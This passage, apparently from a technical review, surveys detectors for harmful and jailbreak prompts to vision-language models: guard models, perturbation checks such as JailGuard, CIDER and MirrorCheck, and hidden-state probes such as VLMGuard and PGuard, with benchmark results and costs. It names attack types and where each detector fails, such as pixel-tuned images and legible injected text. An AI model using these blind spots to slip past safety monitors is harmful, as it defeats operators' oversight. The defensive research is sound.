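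The smaller version takes 0.075 seconds per image on an A100, a data-centre GPU. Helff and colleagues report this figure for labelling images at scale, where a GPU can process many images at once, so a single user might wait longer.

To train LlavaGuard to follow the policy, the researchers took images labelled unsafe, rewrote the policy to permit the violated category, and changed the label to safe. In other samples, they permitted up to three unrelated categories and kept the original label, so that the model could not predict the label just from the presence of an exemption.

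Shieldstral, a 3-billion-parameter model that the French company Mistral AI released in August 2026, returns only a score, which it computes with the formula above. Its input consists of an instruction about strictness, a yes-or-no question and the content to judge. The bakery could ask, "Does this message request the secret bread recipe?" Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Shieldstral*, describe a training set of 54.1 million samples, 4.5 million of which involve images. The set is about 12,000 times as large as LlavaGuard's. According to Mistral AI's *Introducing Shieldstral*, the model runs on one GPU with 16 GB of memory, and anyone can download the weights.

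In much of Shieldstral's training, the same content appears with two similar questions that have different answers. A message encouraging arson, for instance, gets "yes" for a question about physical violence and "no" for a question about a neighbouring category. A model that only detects harmful content in general will get one of the two wrong. Calvi and colleagues tested this training on harm categories that they had designed separately from the training categories. Training on public data gave an F1 of 0.61, and adding the generated pairs raised it to 0.84. The finished model, which blends the weights of three versions, reached 0.91 on the final test. These tests used only text, so they don't measure how well Shieldstral applies a new policy to an image.

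Shieldstral averaged an F1 of 0.838 on three image benchmarks, compared with 0.776 for the next best model, the 7-billion-parameter OmniGuard. But the 7-billion-parameter version of LlavaGuard did best on LlavaGuard's own benchmark, with 0.814.

The training labels may cause trouble with mixed prompts. Calvi and colleagues label an image-text pair unsafe if either part is unsafe on its own, and safe otherwise. The toadstool question is safe by that rule, because the photo and the words are each harmless. Training on such samples leads the model to pass the prompts that a joint reading of image and text ought to catch.

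### Whether the verdict follows the policy

Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *PolicyShiftGuard*, directly tested whether models follow the policy they are given. Their benchmark has 2,000 prompts built from 265 images. Each prompt contains an image and seven rules, one for each kind of risk, and the correct verdict is "unsafe" if the image breaks any of them. All but three of the images are acceptable under some sets of rules and unacceptable under others. For example, a medical photograph showing nudity may be acceptable under a policy for medical education but not under one for families.

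The researchers then took pairs of prompts with the same image and risk but opposite correct verdicts, and counted a pair only if the model got both right. Llama Guard 4 got both right in 1.6% of pairs on average. Random guessing would succeed about 25% of the time, or less often if the guard must also name the violated category. A result this far below chance means that Llama Guard 4 almost always gave an image the same verdict whatever the rules were. It judged the images without any user text, which is not its intended use, so its editable categories may work better on complete prompts. An operator who plans to edit them should still test a few such pairs first.

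Song and colleagues also trained their own guard, PolicyShiftGuard, from the open VLM Qwen2.5-VL. For each training image they used one policy that blocks it and one that permits it, and added this penalty:

penalty = max(0, m − [score under the blocking policy − score under the permitting policy])

Here the score measures how strongly the model favours "unsafe", and m is the required margin. The penalty is zero only when the blocking policy produces a score at least m higher. The 7-billion version got both verdicts right for 72.1% of pairs. Training on the same examples without the penalty lowered its F1 from 0.77 to 0.59. Its accuracy was 86.3% for the kinds of policy used in training and 69.9% for new kinds, compared with 88% and 90% for people. Guard models can evidently learn to follow a written policy, but an operator with unusual rules can expect lower accuracy than the headline figures.

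### Guard models that reason first

A reasoning guard model writes an analysis of the prompt and then its verdict. In *GuardReasoner-VL*, Liu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) trained two such models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, also starting from Qwen2.5-VL. They trained the models to imitate rationales of about five steps each, which GPT-4o wrote for 123,000 samples.

They followed this with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several answers to each sample and the training favours those with higher rewards. The model labels both the user's request and the protected model's response. If a is the share of these labels that are correct, l is the length of the rationale on a scale from 0 to 1, and β is a cap, then the reward for an answer in the proper format is:

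reward = (a − 1) / min(l, β)²

The reward is zero at any length when both labels are correct. When one label is wrong, the reward is −2 for a rationale of length 0.5 and −0.5 for a rationale of length 1, provided the cap is high enough. The formula therefore encourages longer reasoning on prompts the model gets wrong but does not encourage short reasoning on easy prompts.

Across eight tests of harmful prompts, six of them text-only, the smaller model averaged an F1 of 0.787 and the larger 0.791. Their base Qwen2.5-VL models scored 0.535 and 0.565 when merely prompted to judge. This large gain combines the effects of safety training and reasoning. Versions trained to use fewer tokens scored about 0.775.

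*GuardReasoner-Omni* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to video and audio. The researchers trained models of 3 and 7 billion parameters on 181,000 samples. Much larger models wrote the rationales, which a judge model checked for errors and omissions before use.

Their reward does favour brevity. A correct label for the request earns 0.5, and so does a correct label for the response. If both are correct and the answer has L tokens, the reward loses:

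0.4 × tanh(max(0, L − 250) / 250)

A fully correct answer scores 1 if it has 250 tokens or fewer, and about 0.70 at 500 tokens. It scores at least 0.6 at any length, which is more than the 0.5 for getting only one label right. The model therefore cannot raise its score by giving up a correct label to shorten its answer.

Before reinforcement learning, the 7-billion-parameter model wrote an average of 280 tokens per answer and had an F1 of 0.854 on prompts. Reinforcement learning without the brevity term left the length at 280 tokens and raised F1 to 0.861. With the term, the length fell to 177 tokens and F1 was 0.864, so the extra hundred or so tokens apparently hadn't improved the verdicts.

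Zhu and colleagues compared several guards on five image benchmarks. These are the F1 scores:

| Benchmark | Content | Llama Guard 4 (12B) | GuardReasoner-VL (7B) | GuardReasoner-Omni (7B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LlavaGuard | Images | 0.039 | 0.701 | 0.711 |
| UnsafeBench | Images | 0.183 | 0.760 | 0.817 |
| VLGuard | Images | 0.407 | 0.779 | 0.752 |
| SPA-VL | Images with text | 0.486 | 0.774 | 0.996 |
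| HoliSafe | Images with text | 0.365 | 0.744 | 0.926 |

The image-only rows are not a fair test of Llama Guard 4, but it also did poorly on images with text. Zhu and colleagues report an average of 0.924 for GuardReasoner-Omni, weighted by benchmark size. SPA-VL makes up nearly half of the total and was also a source of training data. If the five benchmarks counted equally, the average would be 0.840. HoliSafe is the most informative benchmark because it is the only one that supplied no training data, and it includes prompts whose image and text are unsafe only in combination. GuardReasoner-Omni scored well above its predecessor on HoliSafe.

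*Omni-UBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), an independent test, partly supports this. It ran 15 models on SIUO, the set of harmless-looking images and texts that are dangerous together. The models caught 39% of these pairs on average. GuardReasoner-Omni's larger version caught 73%, but it also flagged about a fifth of ordinary image questions in another part of the benchmark. OmniGuard-7B caught 8% despite doing well on Shieldstral's image benchmarks, so a good score on images alone is weak evidence that a detector will catch dangerous combinations of image and text.

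GuardReasoner-Omni's input has a place for the protected model's response, which does not exist yet when an external detector runs. An operator would have to leave that place empty and should measure the detector's accuracy with it empty.

### What a rationale costs and what it buys

A one-token verdict is ready as soon as prefill ends. Writing a rationale first delays the verdict by one decoding step per token. If each step takes 10 milliseconds, a 280-token answer adds 2.8 seconds and a 177-token answer adds about 1.8. The brevity reward would then cut the delay by about a second per prompt, but the guard would still be far slower than one that answers immediately.

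Song and colleagues timed models on their policy benchmark. In the table, "both right" is the average share of pairs in which the model gave the correct verdict under both policies.

| Model | Output | Accuracy | F1 | Both right | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 (12B) | Verdict | 51.4% | 0.20 | 1.6% | 0.28 |
| GuardReasoner-VL (3B) | Rationale and verdict | 52.2% | 0.59 | 3.2% | 2.08 |
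| GuardReasoner-VL (7B) | Rationale and verdict | 51.6% | 0.58 | 10.5% | 3.30 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | Verdict | 52.3% | 0.47 | 4.4% | 0.09 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, thinking | Rationale and verdict | 62.8% | 0.32 | 17.8% | 20.29 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Verdict | 60.2% | 0.48 | 18.6% | 0.12 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, thinking | Rationale and verdict | 67.2% | 0.52 | 29.8% | 13.10 |
| PolicyShiftGuard (7B) | Verdict | 78.1% | 0.77 | 72.1% | 0.16 |

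The 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL model on which GuardReasoner-VL is based took 0.27 seconds in the same test. The two have the same architecture, so writing the rationale probably accounts for most of the extra three seconds.

F1 is misleading here. About half the prompts should be blocked, so a guard that blocked everything would have an F1 of 0.67 with an accuracy of 50%. GuardReasoner-VL and Llama Guard 4 were both right only slightly more than half the time, but their F1 scores were 0.59 and 0.20 because GuardReasoner-VL flagged too many prompts and Llama Guard 4 flagged too few.

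The two Qwen3.5 models have no special training as guards. Thinking raised their accuracy by 7 to 10.5 percentage points. It also made them 110 to 230 times slower, and few services could accept a 13-second check before every answer.

The benefit disappeared once the models were trained on the task. Song and colleagues fine-tuned the same models on 3,000 examples with rationales or on 3,000 matching examples without them. Without rationales, F1 was higher for both the 7-billion-parameter model (0.73 compared with 0.64) and the 3-billion-parameter model (0.66 compared with 0.62). The researchers suggest that training models directly on the verdict works better than training them on a long explanation. However, on policies unlike those in its training, the 3-billion-parameter model had a slightly higher F1 with rationales (0.50 compared with 0.46).

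Reasoning may help more when the policy is unfamiliar. On Shieldstral's test of new harm categories, GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an OpenAI guard that reasons about text, had an F1 of 0.941, against Shieldstral's 0.913. The two tied at 0.849 on ordinary text benchmarks. But the OpenAI model is nearly seven times as large, so size could explain its lead.

Rationales also let a person check why a guard blocked a prompt, and the guard can write them after the verdict. Zhu and colleagues describe YuFeng-XGuard, a text guard from Alibaba that gives its verdict in its first token and explains it on request. If a VLM guard worked the same way, an operator could request explanations only for blocked prompts, and users whose prompts pass would not have to wait for them.

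### Prompting a general model to judge

The quickest way to get a guard model is to give a general VLM a policy and ask whether a prompt violates it. This needs no training data and can work well if the model is large enough. Omni-UBench, by Wang and colleagues, combines detection of harmful prompts, acceptance of benign ones and resistance to misleading cues into a score out of 100. MiMo-V2.5, a general model with 311 billion parameters, came first with 91.9, and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 87.6. The best dedicated guard, OmniGuard-7B, scored 86.0. Small general models did much worse, with Qwen2.5-Omni-3B scoring 32.3.

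A prompted model's score can depend heavily on the set-up. Zhu and colleagues gave Qwen3-Omni-30B a short instruction to classify requests as harmful or unharmful, with no list of risks, and measured an F1 of 0.476 on VLGuard. Wang and colleagues asked the same model for a verdict and a risk category, and reported an F1 of 0.82 on the same benchmark. The two teams may have used different samples, but the difference in instructions is another likely cause of the gap. A prompted model's low score may therefore be due more to the prompt than to the model.

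Delay is a particular problem for robots. In *Preventing Robotic Jailbreaking via Multimodal Domain Adaptation*, Marchiori, Sinha and colleagues (2025) studied typed commands meant to make a VLM-controlled machine do something dangerous. For a self-driving car, they gave seven general models the command and camera images and asked whether the command was a jailbreak. The 3- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-VL took about 1 to 3 seconds for a single frame and were only 0 to 20% accurate. The 32-billion version reached 100% but took up to 250 seconds when it reasoned over a whole scene. Google's open model Gemma 3 also reached 100% with 12 and 27 billion parameters, and took about 10 to 17 seconds for all frames.

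Gemma 3 reached 98 to 100% with only 4 billion parameters, so size alone did not explain the results. Asking for reasoning helped Gemma 3 slightly but made the smallest Qwen model worse. Using every frame instead of one made the models much slower and hardly changed their accuracy. The researchers' own detector, a small classifier on CLIP embeddings adapted to robot scenes, reached 100% in about 0.08 seconds.

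These accuracy figures are hard to interpret. The researchers describe a test set with equal numbers of safe and unsafe commands, on which a model that always answered "safe" would get 50%. Scores near zero suggest the figures for prompted models cover only the attacks. If so, a model that flagged every command would get 100%, and the comparison leaves out false alarms. The largest Gemma model also helped write the attacks, which may have made them easier for Gemma models to recognise. The computer had an RTX 3090, a consumer graphics card with 24 GB of memory. A model with 32 billion parameters needs about 64 GB at the usual precision, so a server with more graphics memory would probably be much faster.

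Newer models have changed the speed of detection more than its reliability. In Song and colleagues' test, Qwen3.5-4B gave a verdict in 0.09 seconds, but its accuracy was barely above 50%. The large commercial models were better at following policies, though still not dependable. GPT-5.4 was 67.8% accurate and took 1.04 seconds, while Gemini 3 Flash was 74.2% accurate and took 5.96 seconds. Their developers have since released stronger models, so the best prompted models are probably more accurate now.

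Small models with specialised training challenge the robotics finding more strongly. PolicyShiftGuard was more accurate than both of those commercial models and took 0.16 seconds, and Shieldstral matched a text guard nearly seven times its size. The trade-off that Marchiori and colleagues found is thus mainly a limit of prompting models never trained as guards. However, neither PolicyShiftGuard nor Shieldstral has been tested on the robot commands. Many of those commands are harmless in a chat window and dangerous only when a machine carries them out, so a robot's operator would still need to test a guard on robot commands.

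## Altering the prompt and checking whether the result changes

Some of the first detectors for VLMs, from 2023 and 2024, altered the prompt slightly and measured how much the result changed, rather than trying to recognise harmful content. When an attacker adjusts an image's pixels until a model misbehaves, the attack depends on those exact pixels, and a little blur may undo it. A customer who photographs a loaf and asks what kind of bread it is should get much the same answer from a blurred photo. A large change after a small alteration is therefore a sign of an attack. Three methods use this idea, and they differ greatly in how many times they must run the protected model.

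### JailGuard: comparing the model's answers

*JailGuard* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) had the protected model answer eight altered copies of each prompt and then compared the answers. The detector can alter images in ten ways, such as flipping, cropping or covering a small area, and text in eight ways, such as inserting characters or translating it into another language and back. By default, it randomly chooses whether to rotate each image copy, blur it or reduce its number of colours.

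JailGuard turns each answer into an embedding and computes the cosine similarity Sᵢₖ between every two answers i and k. It then divides each answer's similarities by their sum, so that every answer has a list of numbers adding up to one:

Qᵢ(k) = Sᵢₖ / (Sᵢ₁ + Sᵢ₂ + … + Sᵢₙ)

Answers with the same meaning have similar lists. The difference between two lists is their Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when they are identical:

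Dᵢⱼ = sum over all k of Qᵢ(k) × log(Qᵢ(k) / Qⱼ(k))

JailGuard flags the prompt if any two answers differ by at least the threshold, which is 0.025 for images and 0.02 for text. It also flags the prompt if the model refuses every copy, because eight similar refusals would otherwise look like a stable result.

Suppose there are only four copies and three of the answers are identical. If the fourth has a similarity of 0.9 to the others, the largest divergence is about 0.004 and the prompt passes. At a similarity of 0.8, the divergence is 0.019, just below the threshold for text. If the fourth answer is a refusal with a similarity of 0.4, the divergence is about 0.35, so a single refusal is enough to block the prompt.

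The image test used 600 benign prompts and 400 attacks, all of which had worked on MiniGPT-4, an open VLM from 2023. JailGuard caught 88.25% of the attacks, and its overall accuracy was 82.90%, compared with 70.70% for the best alternative. These figures imply that it also flagged 124 benign prompts, or about 21%. On text prompts to GPT-3.5, it caught 86.10% of attacks and flagged about 14% of benign prompts. Zhang and colleagues chose the thresholds and the mix of alterations using 70% of the data but reported results for all of it, so JailGuard would probably do somewhat worse on new prompts.

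Many of the false alarms came from open-ended requests. A request for group-chat names can produce different names each time, even if the prompt is unaltered. More copies make false alarms more likely, because one unusual pair of answers is enough to trigger one, and 8 answers form 28 pairs while 32 form 496. In a smaller test, increasing the copies from 2 to 32 raised the share of image attacks caught from 60% to 100%, but overall accuracy usually peaked at 6 to 14 copies.

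A model that is occasionally overcautious causes a similar problem. Suppose it refuses a harmless question about medication 10% of the time. If the refusals are independent, the model will refuse at least one of eight copies 57% of the time, and JailGuard will usually block the question.

JailGuard misses an attack when the model gives similar harmful answers to all the copies, so it works badly with models that rarely refuse. *Cross-modality Information Check for Detecting Jailbreaking in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2024) tested JailGuard on 800 pairs of a harmful question and an image with altered pixels. JailGuard caught 94.00% of them when protecting GPT-4V, but only 39.50% when protecting LLaVA-1.5-7B and 32.25% when protecting InstructBLIP. An operator could have a more cautious model answer the copies. In a test of 100 text attacks, using GPT-4o instead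 of GPT-3.5 improved detection by 2 to 13%, but at more than twice the price.

A clearly legible instruction should also survive slight alteration, since a request for the secret recipe written on a card is still readable when slightly blurred. JailGuard's own results are better than this reasoning suggests. Half of its 400 image attacks contained harmful keywords as written text, and it missed only 47 attacks in total, so it must have caught at least 153 of those 200. Some alterations were large, with rotations of up to 180 degrees, and MiniGPT-4 may have struggled to read upside-down writing. A newer model that reads it easily would give more consistent answers, so JailGuard would miss more of these attacks. Openly harmful requests in plain text are even harder to detect if the model tends to comply. Qi and colleagues later measured a miss rate of 72% on one set of such requests with LLaVA.

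JailGuard doesn't need access to hidden states, but it runs the protected model on altered copies of the prompt before deciding whether the prompt is an attack. The system has to withhold the answers to these copies from the user, since some may be harmful. If the model can send emails or change files, the operator also has to switch those tools off while the model answers the copies.

### CIDER: removing noise from the image

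Xu and colleagues' detector, CIDER, works without any answers from the protected model. They reasoned that when an attacker tunes an image to make a model answer harmful questions, some of the questions' content ends up in the pixels, so the image's embedding should be closer to the text of a harmful question than an ordinary image's would be. Similarity alone varied too much from one question to another to be a good test, so CIDER measures how much the similarity falls when a denoiser cleans the image.

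The denoiser is a neural network that removes noise in small steps. CIDER runs it for 350 steps and computes a new image embedding every 50, using the encoders of LLaVA-1.5-7B whichever model it is protecting. The score for each cleaned version is:

drop = cos(text, original image) − cos(text, cleaned image)

CIDER blocks the prompt if the drop exceeds the threshold for any of these versions. Xu and colleagues set the threshold so that 95% of clean images, meaning those whose pixels nobody had tampered with, would pass. Every one of these clean images came with a harmful question, so CIDER is designed to pass most harmful questions that accompany an ordinary photo. The 95% figure also doesn't show how often CIDER will block harmless questions, because the researchers used none to set the threshold.

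CIDER caught 79.69% of the 800 pairs used to test JailGuard. It caught 81.37% with a different set of harmful questions and 93.87% with images from another method of altering pixels. With LLaVA as the protected model, the share of pairs that drew a harmful answer fell from 60% to 0%. About a fifth of the pairs got past the detector, but those evidently did not work on LLaVA anyway.

CIDER's effect on ordinary users is less clear. Xu and colleagues report that adding CIDER lowered the protected models' scores on MM-Vet's benign questions by about 30%. They suspect this is because CIDER rejects every prompt whose image it flags. But Qi and colleagues found that CIDER let through 93% of MM-Vet prompts, which is hard to reconcile with such a large drop unless the two teams used different settings. Xu and colleagues also tried passing the cleaned image to the model instead of refusing. This preserved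 the scores but greatly weakened the protection, because many of the cleaned images still worked as attacks.

The method has little change to measure when the attack is in the text. If a customer types a disguised request for the recipe next to an untouched photo of a loaf, cleaning the photo hardly changes its similarity to the text. Handwriting on a card should also remain legible after cleaning, because it is much coarser than the noise a denoiser removes. Xu and colleagues designed CIDER only for images with tuned pixels. To defend against written instructions, they suggest software that extracts writing from images.

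### MirrorCheck: redrawing the image from its description

*MirrorCheck* (Fares, Ziu and colleagues, 2024) mainly addresses altered images that make a model describe something that isn't there. The detector first asks the protected model to describe the image. A text-to-image model then generates a new picture from that description, and image encoders compare it with the original. If the model correctly describes a photo of a loaf, the two pictures should have similar embeddings. If altered pixels make the model describe a bicycle instead, the new picture will show a bicycle and the similarity will be low.

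Qi and colleagues describe MirrorCheck's second image as a denoised copy of the original, but MirrorCheck has no denoising step. If their implementation followed their description, the results they report for MirrorCheck are for a different method.

The score is the cosine similarity of the two image embeddings, averaged over the encoders if there are several. MirrorCheck flags the image when the score is below a threshold. Fares and colleagues choose the threshold that maximises the difference between the share of attacks caught and the false positive rate. This requires labelled examples of attacked and clean images, and they recommend choosing the threshold again for each combination of text-to-image model and encoder. A second version of MirrorCheck picks these models at random for each image and slightly perturbs the encoders, so that an attacker cannot prepare for one fixed combination.

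Each test used 1,000 clean and 1,000 altered images, so guessing would be 50% accurate. The randomised version was 90 to 99% accurate with four older models, most of them built mainly to write captions. It was 85% accurate with LLaVA and 67% accurate with MiniGPT-4. CIDER and JailGuard both reached 85% with MiniGPT-4. The scores of clean and altered images were much closer together with MiniGPT-4 (0.65 and 0.57 in one setting) than with the captioning model UniDiffuser (0.72 and 0.50).

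Accuracy against attackers with full knowledge of the system differed between two tests. In the first, which covered only ten images, it was above 98% with seven or more encoders. In the second, where the attackers had a slightly different objective, it ranged from 50 to 85% when they knew every encoder.

MirrorCheck tests whether the model's description of an image is accurate, not whether the prompt is malicious. An accurately described image will pass even if it shows a weapon, shows a card with a forbidden question on it, or has been tuned to make the model comply with harmful requests. The user's text affects the comparison only if it changes the description.

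False alarms are also a risk. A text-to-image model probably cannot reproduce a tax form or a medical scan from a short description, so a benign image of this kind could get a low score. The tests with VLMs used mainly everyday photographs, which are easier to redraw.

### Counting the model calls

The table shows the work that each method does before it reaches a decision.

| Method | What it compares | When it flags the prompt | Calls to the protected model | Other main work |
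|---|---|---|---|---|
| JailGuard | Answers to altered copies | Any two answers differ too much, or all are refusals | 8 | Embedding the answers |
| CIDER | Image-text similarity before and after cleaning | The similarity falls too far | 0 | 350 denoising steps |
| MirrorCheck | The image and a picture drawn from its description | The similarity is too low | 1 | Generating one image, in 50 steps |

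JailGuard has the model answer n altered copies of the prompt, in addition to generating the answer the user wanted. If each answer takes 10 seconds, eight copies add 80 seconds when the model answers them one after another. Running them together could reduce the extra wait to about 10 seconds, but the model still has to generate all eight answers. Zhang and colleagues estimated that a batch of eight would take up about 25% more memory on MiniGPT-4. They suggest using four to six copies where resources are limited, although this somewhat reduces accuracy.

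MirrorCheck's description is usually short, so its one call to the protected model is quick. Generating and comparing the images takes longer, and the whole check took about 15 seconds per image in the original tests. CIDER added about one second, regardless of the length of the protected model's answer.

JailGuard therefore requires too many generations to run on every prompt, but it could serve as a second check on prompts that a faster detector can't classify with confidence. Sending 2% of prompts to JailGuard would add an average of 0.16 generations per prompt. It may be most useful against injected instructions with harmless wording, which a guard model that checks for violence or drugs would pass. It would be less reliable against a large, legible overlay such as "No bleeding detected", which could mislead the model in the same way in every copy.

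CIDER makes sense only as an addition to a detector that reads the text and any writing in the image. It could help a service that accepts uploads from strangers and has specific reason to expect images whose pixels have been tuned to attack the model. MirrorCheck is better suited to jobs such as labelling a photo archive, where the harm is a wrong description and nobody is waiting for the answer.

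## Reading a model's hidden states instead

JailGuard needs eight extra answers from the protected model to determine how it responds to a prompt. Much of that information is already in the model's hidden states at the end of prefill, before it generates any output. An internal detector that reads these states can be tiny because the large model has already processed the prompt.

Most internal detectors read the hidden state of the prompt's last token. Each token can draw only on the tokens before it, so only the last can reflect the whole prompt, image included. With Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Fang and colleagues measured an AUROC for VLMGuard of 0.920 at the last token, 0.829 at a token one third of the way through, and 0.875 when averaging over all tokens. Such a detector has no 77-token limit and no chunks to merge. The model has also combined the image with the text by this point, so the hidden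 state could in principle reflect a link between toadstools and frying.

*HiddenDetect* (Jiang and colleagues, 2025) measures how strongly the hidden states point in directions associated with refusal. In effect, it flags prompts that already push the model toward refusal. *Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) computes a safety score at each layer and passes the scores to an autoencoder, which flags unusual patterns, much as JailDAM does with its similarity profiles.

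### VLMGuard: rough labels from ordinary traffic

Labelled attacks are scarce, but a running service collects unlabelled prompts every day, and a few of them are malicious. VLMGuard learns from this mixture. It records the last-token hidden state f of every prompt at one middle layer and subtracts the average, μ. A singular value decomposition then finds the directions v₁, v₂ and so on along which the hidden states vary most, each with a number λ that measures the amount of variation. The score of a prompt is:

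κ = (1/k) × (sum of λⱼ × [(f − μ) · vⱼ]² over the top k directions)

The reasoning is that benign prompts largely determine the average and lie near it, while malicious ones lie further out and stretch the cloud of points in their direction. Suppose k is 1 and λ₁ is 10. A benign prompt with a projection of 0.5 scores 2.5, and a malicious one with a projection of 3 scores 90. An oddly worded but harmless prompt with a projection of 1.5 scores 22.5. Because the projection is squared, a prompt equally far out on the opposite side gets the same score, so κ measures how unusual a prompt is rather than how malicious it is.

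Fang and colleagues prove a lower bound on the difference between the average malicious and benign scores, for a version of κ without the weights λ:

difference ≥ (1 − 2π) × α × Δ² − 2kσ²

Here π is the malicious share of the mixture, and Δ is the distance between the average hidden states of the two groups. The top k directions capture a share α of Δ², and the variance within each group is at most σ². The bound is informative only if the groups are far apart compared with the spread within them.

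Detection also works better when attacks are not too rare. The proof that the single top direction lines up well with the difference between the groups requires π(1 − π)Δ² to be at least twice the largest variance within the groups. If 0.5% of prompts are malicious, Δ² has to be about 400 times that variance, compared with 22 times at 10%. Using several directions relaxes the requirement. In the experiments, AUROC rose from 0.882 with 0.1% malicious prompts to 0.967 with 10%.

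A threshold on κ then splits the prompts into suspects and the rest. In one mixture of 1,281 prompts, only 6 were malicious. The threshold picked out 20 suspects, of which 5 were malicious and 15 benign, and it missed one attack. VLMGuard trains a small three-layer network h on these rough labels by minimising:

L = average over suspects of log(1 + e^(−h)) + average over the rest of log(1 + e^h)

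Each group contributes its own average, so the 20 suspects count as much in total as the other 1,261 prompts.

This second stage makes the detector withstand paraphrase. The main directions of variation also reflect phrasing, length and style. When Fang and colleagues translated benign prompts into another language and back, the meaning stayed the same but κ rose, and many of the reworded prompts scored like attacks. The classifier's scores for reworded prompts and attacks were much further apart. The researchers attribute this to the classifier's use of the full hidden state instead of a few directions, which lets it fit a boundary that ignores differences in wording. Most prompts with unusual phrasing are labelled benign, so phrasing is a poor predictor of the label.

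VLMGuard's AUROC averaged 0.930 on LLaVA-1.6-7B and 0.948 on Qwen2.5-VL-7B across three test sets. When the researchers asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B to rate how dangerous each prompt was, its ratings reached only 0.725. The 72-billion-parameter version reached 0.853 and GPT-5.4 0.894. A small model's hidden states can evidently separate malicious from benign prompts much better than its written ratings do. The comparison favours VLMGuard somewhat, because it learned from prompts in the same collections as the test prompts, while the prompted models saw no examples.

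The method still needs some labels. Fang and colleagues used 100 labelled prompts to choose the layer, the number of directions and the threshold for suspects. In two of the three tests, the unlabelled mixture contained only 4 or 6 attacks, so the labelled set may well have contained more attacks than the mixture did. Adding benign prompts without adding attacks lowered AUROC from 0.978 with 100 benign prompts to 0.920 with 1,275, and the researchers suggest periodically removing benign prompts from the pool.

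### Comparing closeness to benign and malicious examples

An operator who does have labelled attacks can train a detector on them instead of guessing. *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* (December 2025) describes a detector that is trained on 1,000 benign and 1,000 malicious prompts and measures which group a new prompt is closer to.

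The method starts by choosing a layer. It uses pairs of prompts that are nearly identical except that one is safe and the other is not, so topic and style cannot explain any separation. At each layer it measures the width of the gap between the two groups, how tightly each group clusters, and this ratio:

R = (distance between the two group centres) / (average spread of the two groups)

Middle layers worked best, specifically layers 14 to 16 in LLaVA-1.6-7B and 20 to 22 in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. A small network then compresses the hidden state from several thousand numbers to 256. Training moves prompts from the same dataset closer together, moves prompts from different datasets apart, and separates the centre of the benign prompts from that of the malicious ones.

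The method has two versions. The nearest-neighbour version computes:

s = (distance to the 50th nearest benign example) − (distance to the 50th nearest malicious example)

The other version treats each training dataset as a cloud with centre μ and covariance Σ. It measures distance in units of the cloud's own spread, which is the Mahalanobis distance:

D(z) = √((z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ))

The score is the distance to the closest benign cloud minus the distance to the closest malicious one. In both versions, a higher score means a more suspicious prompt.

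The first medical scan a service receives might lie at a distance of 1.10 from the benign examples and 1.05 from the malicious ones, which gives a score of 0.05. An attack might also lie 1.10 from the benign examples but only 0.40 from the malicious ones, which gives a score of 0.70. A detector built only from benign examples would measure 1.10 in both cases, so it could not tell the scan from the attack.

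The table compares these scores with HiddenDetect and with the external version of JailDAM that has two autoencoders. The test prompts came from different sources from the training prompts, or used a type of attack excluded from training. For the contrastive scores, each row gives the result for the most accurate of the three layers.

| Detector | Source of the numbers | Accuracy | Attacks caught | False positive rate | AUROC |
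|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JailDAM, two autoencoders | CLIP | 84.5% | 93.4% | 24.4% | 0.915 |
| HiddenDetect | LLaVA-1.6-7B | 81.6% | 79.9% | 16.8% | 0.901 |
| Nearest neighbours | LLaVA-1.6-7B | 92.0% | 94.1% | 10.1% | 0.977 |
| Mahalanobis | LLaVA-1.6-7B | 91.0% | 97.2% | 15.2% | 0.986 |
| HiddenDetect | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 76.5% | 85.4% | 37.3% | 0.799 |
| Nearest neighbours | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 89.2% | 96.1% | 17.8% | 0.963 |
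| Mahalanobis | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 87.0% | 98.2% | 24.2% | 0.981 |

The contrastive scores beat the CLIP detector on both models by 2.5 to 7.5 points of accuracy. HiddenDetect did worse than the CLIP detector on both, so access to hidden states does not guarantee better detection.

These rows differ in both the scoring method and the source of the numbers, but a simpler experiment in the same paper changes only the source. The researchers trained plain distance detectors on 414 benign questions, once with LLaVA's hidden states and once with embeddings from the separate FLAVA model. With Mahalanobis distance, the AUROC was 0.994 for the hidden states and 0.977 for FLAVA. With nearest neighbours, it was 0.964 for the hidden states and 0.887 for FLAVA. Hidden states did better with both measures, but FLAVA with Mahalanobis distance beat hidden states with nearest neighbours. The researchers described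 the test as easy, so the gap could be wider on harder prompts.

Training is also unstable. The compression network has about a million parameters but is trained on only 2,000 examples. Over 20 runs, the false positive rate of the nearest-neighbour version on LLaVA averaged 10%, with a standard deviation of 6 percentage points. *SALLIE* reports three runs of this version on the open model Gemma-3-4B that differed only in their random starting point. Their F1 scores on typed prompts were 0.94, 0.95 and 0.32. A team using this method should train several copies and test each one before choosing.

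### PGuard: weighting the layers at each token

Choosing a single layer assumes that the useful signal always appears at the same depth. Lin, Wu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *PGuard*, describe a detector from Alibaba that combines several layers and changes the mixture from token to token. For token t and layer i, with hidden state hₜᵢ, it computes a score using a learned list of weights w, and turns the scores into shares:

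sₜᵢ = w · hₜᵢ

gₜᵢ = exp(sₜᵢ) / (sum of exp(sₜⱼ) over the layers j)

xₜ = sum of gₜᵢ × hₜᵢ over the layers i

If three layers have scores of 2, 1 and 0 at one token, their shares are 67%, 24% and 9%. At another token, the last layer might have the largest share. The layers themselves stay the same from token to token, because PGuard compares many layers in a first round of training and then permanently keeps three, such as layers 20, 24 and 28 in Qwen3.5-9B.

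The simplest version of PGuard classifies each xₜ separately. Another version also keeps running averages of each layer's hidden states:

mₜ = α × hₜ + (1 − α) × mₜ₋₁

It keeps several such averages with different values of α. The influence of earlier tokens fades quickly when α is large, but a small α lets an average still reflect a request made much earlier in the prompt. An attention step combines the averages with the current token. A third version pools all the prompt's tokens with learned weights and feeds the result to a recurrent network. Every version outputs probabilities for 29 kinds of risk, each with its own threshold. PGuard keeps scoring while the model writes, so it also works as an output monitor. Training used about 229,000 text samples and 98,000 samples with images, and did not change the protected model.

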